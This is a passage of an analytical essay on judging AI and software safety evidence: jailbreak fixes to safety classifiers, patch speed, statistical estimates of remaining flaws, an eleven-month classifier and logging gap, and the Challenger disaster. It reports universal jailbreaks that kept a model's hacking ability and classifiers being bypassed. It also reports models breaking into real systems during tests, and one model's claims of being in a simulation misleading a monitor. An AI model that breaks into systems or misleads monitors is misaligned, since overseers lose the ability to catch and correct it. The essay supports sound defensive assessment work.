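The fix also raised the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thought the classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and that training it on more harmless examples could correct this. A developer can reduce successful attacks by blocking more of everything, so an assessor needs the rates of both successful attacks and wrongly blocked requests to tell whether a classifier has become better at recognising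 attacks or only stricter.

A fix may also work against jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Anthropic argued this in February 2026, citing overlapping weaknesses among the known ones. The company's 2025 report offers some support, where it said that training against one category of jailbreak could protect against entirely different categories that the developers had kept out of the training.

Known jailbreaks may overlap because the people who find them work in similar ways. OpenAI's outside testers carry techniques from one model to the next. In software, Google has noticed that researchers and attackers increasingly find the same flaws, partly because they read the same research. A fix for a tester's discovery may therefore also break the exploits of attackers who search in the usual places, but it offers less reassurance against someone who tries a new approach.

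Anthropic could test whether a fix removes a whole class of jailbreaks by fixing only some of the ones it knows about and checking whether the others stop working. The jailbreaks left out of the fix would be most useful if they came from testers who had never seen each other's methods.

### When testers attack the fixed system

Unlike Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the tests of GPT-5.6 let attackers respond to fixes. OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to UK AISI's reports, but the testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact.

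By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to turn up similar ones, which should not happen if the fixes had closed the whole class.

OpenAI's own automated testing shows that a perfect defence score may cover only one attack. The company used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further work on 0%. OpenAI specified that the 0% applied to "this attack".

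The fixes may have been useful despite the AISI results. The testers had inside information about the classifiers, which made fixes much easier to work around. OpenAI also didn't report how long each round took, so later jailbreaks may have taken longer to find. If they did, the fixes were making attacks harder even though they hadn't removed the whole class of flaws.

The results of Anthropic's experiment and AISI's tests are compatible, even ignoring the differences between the two companies' systems. A retrained classifier may stop most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum and change a few words, but a skilled team that can study the new classifier and keep trying may still get through within a day. An assessor could therefore lower the estimated risk from copied attacks after a fix like this but leave the estimate for a determined group almost unchanged.

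### How to tell whether a class is closed

The minimum test of a fix is to run the reported exploit again, and one of Microsoft's Internet Explorer patches would have failed it. Passing this test shows only that the fix blocks that exploit. Checking whether the fix removed the underlying weakness requires attacking it with new variants that the developer didn't use when building the fix.

How much a test of a fix shows depends on how many attack variants testers try and how much those variants differ. Suppose testers try 100 variants and none works. If 3% of all such variants could still get through, the chance of that result would be about 5%. A success rate above 3% is therefore unlikely, but the test can't distinguish 1% from zero. The result also applies only to variants like the ones tried, so a hundred rewordings of one prompt are much weaker evidence than a hundred attacks built in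 different ways.

The people who write the variants should not see the fix at first. A developer who has just blocked one spelling of a database command will naturally test other spellings, and may never think to test the login page. Outsiders who don't know what the developer changed are more likely to try something the fix wasn't built for. They should then see the fix and try again, because real attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program or probe a classifier until they learn what it blocks. Anthropic does something like this by running a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys significant changes to its classifiers.

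Stone also recommended that vendors show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, because that person may notice if it misses the underlying cause. She suggested looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Both checks are harder in an AI model, where there may be no faulty code to compare or search for.

A fix can also cause new failures. After Project Zero showed that a patch for Google's Chrome browser was incomplete, Google released a more cautious one, which introduced another security flaw. A fix to a classifier may make it block more harmless requests, as in Anthropic's biology test.

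Old flaws can also return. In 2013, developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, but a 2016 change undid the fix, and attackers exploited the flaw in 2022. Developers therefore need to keep old exploits and rerun them after every update, and AI developers need to do the same with each new model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, although it also refused far fewer harmless prompts. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the further protection from OpenAI's classifiers.

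Finally, the tests have to cover the system people use. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem in the deployed system kept AISI from verifying how well the final version held up. The updates may have worked, but an assessor would have to record the fix as unverified.

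## What patch speed says about flaws not yet found

An assessor who confirms that a fix works may still know little about the rest of the system. Many people take a quick fix as a good sign for the whole product, reasoning that a developer who responds within hours probably takes security seriously, so few other flaws are likely to remain. An assessor can test this inference by asking how likely a quick fix would be if the product had many other flaws.

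### When the discovery outweighs the fix

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose a system is either robust, with few flaws, or fragile, with many, and an assessor thinks the two are equally likely. A month of testing has a 30% chance of turning up a flaw if the system is robust and a 90% chance if it is fragile. The testers find one, and the developer fixes it within a day. Suppose developers of robust systems manage this 90% of the time and developers of fragile systems 80% of the time. The assessor started at even odds, or 1, and multiplies by the likelihood ratio for each event:

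**odds that the system is robust = 1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 0.375**

Odds of 0.375 to 1 are a probability of about 27%. The discovery alone would have lowered the probability from 50% to 25%, and the quick fix raised it by only two points. An assessor who ends up more confident in the system than before the discovery has failed to count the discovery itself as evidence.

Under the same assumptions, a slow fix would have been stronger evidence than a quick one. Developers of robust systems are slow 10% of the time and developers of fragile ones 20% of the time, so a slow fix halves the odds that the system is robust, lowering the probability to about 14%.

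These figures are invented, and different ones would give different results. The chances of a quick fix are similar for fragile systems and others because speed depends largely on staffing, on how hard the flaw is to correct, and on whether the developer hosts the product. A quick fix would cancel out the effect of the discovery on the estimate only if developers of fragile systems managed one just 30% of the time.

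Finding a flaw can also be weak evidence. If hundreds of people are looking for jailbreaks, the chance that somebody finds one might be 99% for a robust model and almost 100% for a fragile one. The discovery then barely changes the probability that the model is robust, which ends up at about 53%. For products like this, an assessor learns more from how many flaws people find and how much work each one takes.

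Developers can remove flaws quickly from a product that still has many. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues compared the Firefox browser with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. Firefox's vulnerabilities had a shorter average lifetime, measured from the release that introduced them to the patch, but Firefox had almost ten times as many for the same amount of code. A comparison of two products can't establish a general rule, and the lifetimes don't measure patch speed alone because they include the time taken to find each flaw. Firefox also has a much larger community of developers, which could shorten the lifetimes and raise the count.

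A fast response can coincide with the discovery of many flaws. Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) that the project would publish its October release a few weeks early because of one serious flaw. The same release would fix 21 other vulnerabilities.

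### The flaws that patch times leave out

A developer's average patch time covers only flaws that somebody found, reported and persuaded the developer to accept. Public records cover even fewer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that Anthropic had counted more than 23,000 findings from the project, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some of the others may be duplicates, minor bugs or flaws waiting for a fix, but anyone who calculates patch times from the catalogue is using only about half a percent of the project's findings.

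Developers also tend to fix easy flaws first, and the average patch time usually leaves out flaws they haven't fixed yet. Suppose a developer receives ten reports on 1 March. It fixes six in one day each, and the other four are still open at the end of the month, so the average for March is one day. If it fixes those four on 1 April, after 31 days, the average for all ten rises to 13 days.

The curl project had a backlog of this kind in November 2026. Anthropic's automated scanning service had sent it 45 reports, of which 41 identified real problems, mostly ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that eleven of the 41 were still open. An average fix time calculated that day would have covered only the other thirty.

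An assessor can avoid this error by calculating what share of the flaws reported in a given month were still open after 7, 30 and 90 days. In the March example, 40% were still open after 30 days, which is more informative than the one-day average.

Patch times become even less useful when managers make them a target. Staff can measure from when they confirm a report instead of when it arrives. They can block the reported exploit and leave its variants open, or classify a difficult flaw as an ordinary bug. They may also stop looking for flaws that would take months to fix. Each of these improves the average patch time without making the product safer. A developer that searches its own product thoroughly may have worse figures than one that doesn't search at all.

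Figures can also shift without anyone intending to mislead. Overworked curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, so the project's near-zero count for that month isn't evidence that the software had fewer flaws. By November they had also begun to raise the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. An assessor comparing two periods therefore needs to check that the developer accepted and classified reports the same way in both.

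### Estimating what remains from repeat discoveries

How often testers rediscover known flaws is better evidence about unknown flaws than patch speed is. If testers keep finding flaws that the developer already knows about, the same kind of testing would probably find few others, but if almost everything they report is new, it would probably find many more.

Suppose a developer has ten reports about one version of its product. Seven describe flaws that nobody else reported, and the other three all describe the same flaw. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will be new:

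**chance that the next report describes a new flaw ≈ flaws reported exactly once ÷ all reports**

The result is 7 ÷ 10, or about 70%. Seven of the ten reports would have described a new flaw if they had arrived last, and the other three would have described one the developer already knew about. If the next report is like the previous ten, it has about a 70% chance of describing a new flaw. If there had been 100 reports and only seven described flaws reported once, the chance would be 7%.

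With ten reports, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. It also doesn't give the number of flaws left, because a 7% chance of finding a new one could come from one flaw that is fairly easy to find or from thousands that are each very hard to find.

Capture-recapture does estimate the number. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For software, two teams search the same version separately:

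**estimated total flaws = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both**

If team A finds 8 flaws, team B finds 10, and 2 of those flaws are found by both, the estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 2, or 40. This assumes that team B, which found a quarter of team A's flaws, also found a quarter of all the flaws in the system. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about 24 remain. If they had found 6 flaws in common, the estimated total would be about 13. They would have found 12 of those, leaving about one.

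Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. If the teams had found one flaw in common instead of two, the estimate would have been 80, and with three, about 27.

Capture-recapture assumes the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost never true. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 9.8 flaws and they share about 6.4, nearly all of them easy. The method then gives an estimate of about 15 flaws, when the system has 100.

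The estimate can also be too high. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) noted that fuzzing often finds different flaws from those that people find by studying the code. If one team uses fuzzing and another studies the code, they may find few of the same flaws even when few remain to be found.

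AI tools can create the opposite problem by making the number of remaining flaws look too small. Stenberg (2026) observed in *Approaching zero bugs?* that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports. Ten people who run the same AI model on the same code may behave more like one tester than ten, so their reports overlap heavily even when many flaws remain.

Fast fixes interfere with both methods because once a developer fixes a flaw, nobody can find it again in the current version. If the developer fixes everything within a day, hardly any flaw gets a second report, and the Good-Turing estimate stays close to 100% no matter how few flaws remain. To get a useful estimate, the developer has to let several teams search the same version and compare their results before counting the fixes.

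For jailbreaks, the assessor also has to decide what counts as the same flaw. Almost every report is new if each new wording counts as a separate jailbreak, but most may be repeats if all role-play jailbreaks count as one. The testers should agree on the rule before they start, because otherwise someone could later choose the rule that gives the answer they want.

### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

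Every correct fix removes a flaw, but the risk from unknown flaws falls noticeably only if the number remaining does too. Researchers have disagreed since the mid-2000s about whether fixes lower that number enough to matter.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that people were running out of flaws to find. If they were, the rate of discovery in a given version of a program should fall as it ages. He found no reliable decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which developers introduced them. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery.

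Rescorla's most favourable estimate was that half of all existing flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. At that rate, about three quarters would still be unknown after a year. The estimate probably overstated how quickly the number of unknown flaws falls, because his records ended in 2003 and missed flaws found later. He concluded from the data that this number might not be shrinking at all, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them.

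Ozment and Schechter thought the dates in Rescorla's data were too unreliable to settle the matter. For *Milk or Wine*, they traced each OpenBSD flaw through the source code to find when it first appeared. They studied seven and a half years of reports and concentrated on flaws that were already in the code at the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall.

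The decline was slow, though. The first half of the original flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. One statistical model estimated that the 87 original flaws found by the end were 67.6% of the total, which implies that about 42 remained after seven and a half years of work by a team known for its attention to security. The researchers also counted 53 flaws in code that the developers had added or changed since the start, so new flaws were replacing many of the old ones.

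The 67.6% figure deserves some caution because only one of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably. In his dissertation, Ozment declined to apply such a model to a data set because the discoveries weren't independent. He had also estimated a faster decline in an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), but later added a note that more data showed the depletion starting later and going more slowly.

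Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and found that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both OpenBSD and Firefox, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer. Rescorla may still have been right that his data showed no clear trend, because a slow decline is hard to see over a few years in several products that receive uneven attention.

### How often people find the same flaw

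A fix hinders attackers only if they would have used the flaw it removes. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often separate groups find the same flaw.

Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix when their owners found them. Outsiders discovered and disclosed less than 1% of these flaws over a typical 90 days, about 6% over a year, and 40% over the full 14 years. So even if developers had patched every disclosed flaw immediately, the owners would still have had about 94% of their flaws after a year.

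Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities they studied in widely used software, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version of the study, written after the researchers found that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's records were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports by one person.

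The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues compared the discoveries of different people who all reported flaws to developers, while Ablon and Bogart compared the public's discoveries with those of specialists who kept theirs secret. Herr and colleagues also noted that an intelligence agency can combine flaws that a less capable group would find useless, so the two may look for different flaws.

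Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for a low overlap between the flaws that different groups find. Flaws may be so plentiful that two groups rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people discover any given flaw. If flaws are plentiful, a fix barely inconveniences an attacker, who can find another. If they are hard to find, the attacker loses one that would be hard to replace. An assessor can't tell which explanation is true from the overlap alone, and needs to know how much work each new discovery takes.

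Different people also tend to find the same flaw at around the same time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. If people tend to look in the same places at the same time, a high overlap in what they find may mean only that they searched those places well.

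### What AI searches found in 2026

AI gave developers a new way to test whether flaws are running out, by searching code that people and older tools had already searched for years. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Some had gone unnoticed for decades in heavily tested projects. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, the model read the history of changes, found a past security fix, and then found similar code that the developers had not corrected.

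Firefox shows how much the apparent number of flaws depends on who is looking. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. A later search with an early version of the more capable Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, about twelve times as many, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI can find every kind of flaw, developers could in principle remove them all. But Mozilla's results could not include a flaw that neither the model nor a researcher could find, so the absence of such flaws is weak evidence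 that they don't exist.

The record at curl is less encouraging. Its developers regularly ran four established analysis tools and fixed whatever they found, until the tools reported nothing. A batch of AI-assisted reports then led to 50 more fixes, according to etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site. In May 2026, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. The project's next three releases fixed 49 vulnerabilities in total, by the counts in its announcements. By November it had confirmed 81 in 2026, compared with the 50 or so that Stenberg had forecast in April. Some may have been introduced after the Mythos test, but that one result, even from a very capable tool, was clearly a poor guide to what others would find.

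Stenberg proposed measuring progress by the age of newly found flaws. If developers have removed nearly all the old flaws, the ones people find should be recent. As of April 2026, neither the average age of curl's vulnerabilities at discovery nor the rate of bug fixes had begun to fall, so he concluded that the project was not close to running out of flaws. He acknowledged that one project is a weak basis for a general conclusion. The test is still useful because it doesn't depend on how quickly the developer fixes each flaw.

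However, a large number of flaws doesn't necessarily mean a large risk. MeriTalk reported that Jay Gazlay of CISA had seen a "tremendous number of vulnerabilities" in software that nobody had formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to behave as specified. In the same speech, he said that most vulnerabilities can be ignored. Curl's October release contained only the third flaw since 2021 that the project rated High or above. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in November, the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. The stricter standard for low-severity flaws explains part of that result, but finding so few serious flaws after so much searching is some reassurance about curl.

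### When a record of fixes supports a lower rating

Repeated fixing can be good evidence that few flaws remain, provided that new ones become harder to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, reasoned that if flaws are running out, developers should fix fewer over time, with longer gaps between fixes. But they found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a fall in fixes might mean only that fewer people were working on them.

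For this reason, an assessor needs to compare discoveries with effort. Suppose two developers each report the same number of new flaws every quarter but spend different amounts of time on testing:

| Quarter | New flaws found by each | Testing hours at developer A | Testing hours at developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 7 | 100 | 58 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 8 |

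The rate at which Developer A's testers found flaws fell from 12 per 100 hours to one, which is good evidence that its fixes are leaving fewer flaws that these testers can find. Developer B's testers found about 12 per 100 hours throughout the year, and their reports fell only because they did less testing. If both developers fixed every flaw within a day, their patch times would not show this difference.

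Even developer A should bring in testers with new methods before relying on the trend, since curl's old tools also stopped finding anything. If the new testers also find little, the case for a lower rating becomes much stronger. For an AI model, the assessor should also check that the developer hasn't replaced the model or its classifiers during the year, because the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

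Patch speed is better evidence of how the developer will respond to the next flaw. If a developer has fixed each of its last twenty flaws within two days, it will probably fix the next one quickly too. That speed reduces the future risk even from flaws that nobody has found yet, but only once the developer learns of them. Rescorla doubted that finding flaws made software safer, but thought faster patching was likely to be worthwhile.

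The developer must also be able to keep up that speed when many reports arrive together. The curl team could bring a release forward for one serious flaw, but by October 2026 its key maintainers were all overloaded. The project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help, although Stenberg admitted this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. A record of one-day fixes from a year with five reports is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer would fix fifty flaws that an AI model found in one morning.

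## What it shows when no harm was found

Assessors who call a flaw low risk because it was hard to exploit or quickly patched often add that there is no evidence anyone exploited it. That can be true because nobody looked or because somebody searched thoroughly and found nothing.

### When finding nothing counts

Suppose a company learns that one of its databases was open to outsiders for a month. An assessor puts the chance that somebody misused it at 20%. The company then checks its logs and finds no misuse. How much this should lower the estimate depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the check would have found misuse if there had been any:

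**odds of misuse after finding none = odds before × (1 − detection rate)**

Finding no misuse lowers the odds that any occurred by 90% if the checks would catch 90% of misuse, but by only 20% if they would catch 20%.

| Detection rate | Chance of misuse before the check | Chance after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.2% |

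A company that kept no logs belongs in the top row. It can truthfully write "no evidence of exploitation", but the estimate should stay at 20%.

The detection rate depends on how much of the activity the check covers and how often it recognises misuse in what it covers. If the company has logs for 60% of its servers and its analysts would recognise 90% of the attacks in them, the detection rate is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Reading the same logs more carefully could raise it to 60% at most.

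A weak check is still fairly good at ruling out widespread misuse. With a detection rate of 20%, the company would miss a single intruder 80% of the time, but if there were ten acting independently, it would miss all of them only 11% of the time. The check is therefore useful for a risk like spam, where a lone offender does little damage, but much less useful when one person could use what they learned to make a weapon.

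Some harm also takes time to appear. A thief may wait a year before using stolen passwords, so a search for victims in the week after a fix is less likely to find them than the same search a year later.

### The rule of three

Often the company can check only a sample. If it finds no cases in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Above that rate, finding no cases would be surprising, meaning it would have less than a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

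Suppose a company with 60,000 customers checks 300 of them at random and finds no attacks. The rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 600 victims. If the check detects only half of all attacks, that limit doubles to 2%, or 1,200 victims.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. The rule also fails if the trials aren't independent or don't resemble the cases the assessor cares about. If all 300 customers are small shops, the result is a poor guide to whether anyone attacked the banks.

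### Eleven months without filters or logs

While Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons weren't running on its human feedback platforms, roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. This gap in coverage is a good test of how much a search that finds no harm can show.

Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reported that many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers the company plans for. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to the report that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer.

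The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. A conversation that should have raised an alarm went ahead, and no reviewer heard about it. The absence of alerts during those eleven months was no evidence of safety, because the detection rate was zero.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French account of the report, attributes 378 of the other 440 to deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse,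 though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

### How strong the search was

This search was much better than those behind most claims of "no evidence". It covered every message instead of a sample, and people read every flagged conversation except those from Anthropic's staff or a red-teaming exercise.

It is harder to judge how often Sonnet 5 would have recognised real misuse. The red-teaming exercises offer a way to measure this, because participants deliberately asked for harmful material on the same platforms. For example, if Anthropic's records listed 500 red-teaming conversations about biological weapons and Sonnet 5 had flagged 378 of them, its detection rate for these conversations would be about 76%. The rate for real attackers would probably be lower, since they have more reason to disguise what they want.

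If Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of flagging each person who misused the models, it would miss a lone misuser half the time, but would miss all of five misusers only 3% of the time. The search would then be good evidence that there weren't many misusers, but weak evidence that there were none.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the evidence. Staff read 30 and found no misuse, but by the rule of three, up to a tenth of the 378 transcripts, or more than 30, could still have been misuse. Given the footnote about red-teaming jobs, a malicious contractor would also most likely have been in this group. Reading more transcripts might not settle the matter, because a red-teamer who wants a weapon may type the same questions as one who is doing the job properly. Checking who the red-teamers were, and whether they kept asking after finishing their assignments, might reveal more.

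Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A short conversation is less useful to someone building a weapon if the work takes repeated help over weeks. This reason is weaker if one good answer is enough, as thezvi has argued it may be.

The conclusion still seems reasonable, largely because very few people want to build biological weapons, and any who did would also have needed access to these platforms. If an assessor puts the chance of serious misuse at 2% before the search, and the search had a 50% chance of detecting such misuse, the chance after finding nothing is about 1%. Most of the reassurance comes from the low starting figure, so the assessor needs to defend that figure as well as the search.

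### A search that missed a case

In its July 2026 review of hacking tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, but it missed another. The Office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for about three months, and saw nothing in Anthropic's response to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

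Anthropic explained in September that its scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. This incident happened in January, while the earliest of the first three happened in April. Reviewing the scanned transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered it, because the scan did not include the transcripts that contained it.

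Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check. If it had only a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have caught all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so the search might more easily miss an unfamiliar kind of incident.

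Anthropic also tested whether its new monitoring would have caught the three original incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor's average detection rate can therefore overstate how well it catches the most serious cases.

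Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends regularly feeding a monitor inputs that should set it off, because a lack of alerts can mean either that there is nothing to report or that the monitor has failed. Anthropic already sends test prompts to the cloud platforms that sell its models. Sending one to the contractor platforms in May 2025 would probably have exposed the classifier gap on the first day.

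### Why the rating rose although nobody found harm

Anthropic also concluded from the gap that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. That conclusion is about the rest of the company's safeguards, so it is consistent with Anthropic's view that this gap probably did no harm.

Suppose an assessor expects a company to have one undiscovered gap, and thinks each gap has a 1% chance of leading to serious misuse. The expected number of serious misuses is 0.01. The company then finds a gap that had been open for eleven months. After a search finds no misuse, the assessor lowers the chance that this gap led to serious misuse to 0.1%, but now thinks, because of the discovery, that there are probably three more gaps. The expected number rises to 0.031, about three times the earlier figure, even though the known gap is very unlikely to have led to any serious misuse.

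How much the estimate should rise depends on what the gap shows about the company's processes. A typing error on one server might be only weak evidence of problems elsewhere. In this case, a single setting disabled both a safeguard and the record that it was missing, and nobody noticed for almost a year. thezvi thought Anthropic was right to worry most about similar mistakes. He added that if somebody told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them entirely rather than used a jailbreak.

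At the same time, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In February it had counted real-time classifiers among the protections on its more capable models but had not considered the feedback platforms.

It makes sense to raise the rating of a past risk even after learning that it probably led to no harm. A risk rating describes what could have happened given the safeguards in place, and Anthropic had been wrong about those safeguards. Similarly, someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still took a serious risk, and would be right to say so the next morning.

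The August report raised a second rating, for the separate danger that AI models act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that this increase was due to recent cybersecurity incidents. An assessor shouldn't cite the increase as a result of the classifier gap.

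### How people judge a lucky escape

The classifier gap was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Anthropic treated it as a warning, though experiments suggest that many people would have found it reassuring.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made similar decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

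Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. There was a 95% chance of a severe storm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), which Dillon and Tinsley wrote with Peter Madsen, reports that three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

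Both groups put the risk of failure at 40%, so the people who knew about the escapes had become more comfortable with the danger without concluding that it was smaller. A lower estimate could have justified some of the difference between the groups. With a 40% chance of failure in each severe storm, the rover would survive three only 22% of the time, so a participant who knew of three such escapes might reasonably suspect that the true rate was lower.

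How people describe a near miss can change its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. When participants saw a past near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, they took more risk than people who hadn't had one. When the description made clear that a disaster had almost happened, this effect disappeared or reversed, and people were more willing to take precautions.

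These experiments used invented scenarios, and professional risk assessors may do better, although the NASA staff in the 2008 study made the same mistake as the students. The results are a practical reason to be careful with wording. "No evidence of misuse in 133 million exchanges" and "no working filter or alarm for eleven months" describe the same event, but a reader who sees only the first will probably be too reassured.

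### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen O-rings damaged by gas on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle had landed safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), describes how officials had used the earlier damage as an argument for safety. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

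Feynman objected that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred," because the designers had never intended the rings to erode. A bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam doesn't have a safety factor of three just because it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion was deeper on some flights than others, so nothing guaranteed that it would stop at a third the next time.

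He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could hardly have settled the disagreement. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure would complete 24 flights safely about 79% of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance would almost always do so. By the rule of three, the record was compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/24, or about 12%. Even that limit applies only if conditions stay similar, and Challenger launched in much colder weather than any shuttle before it. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

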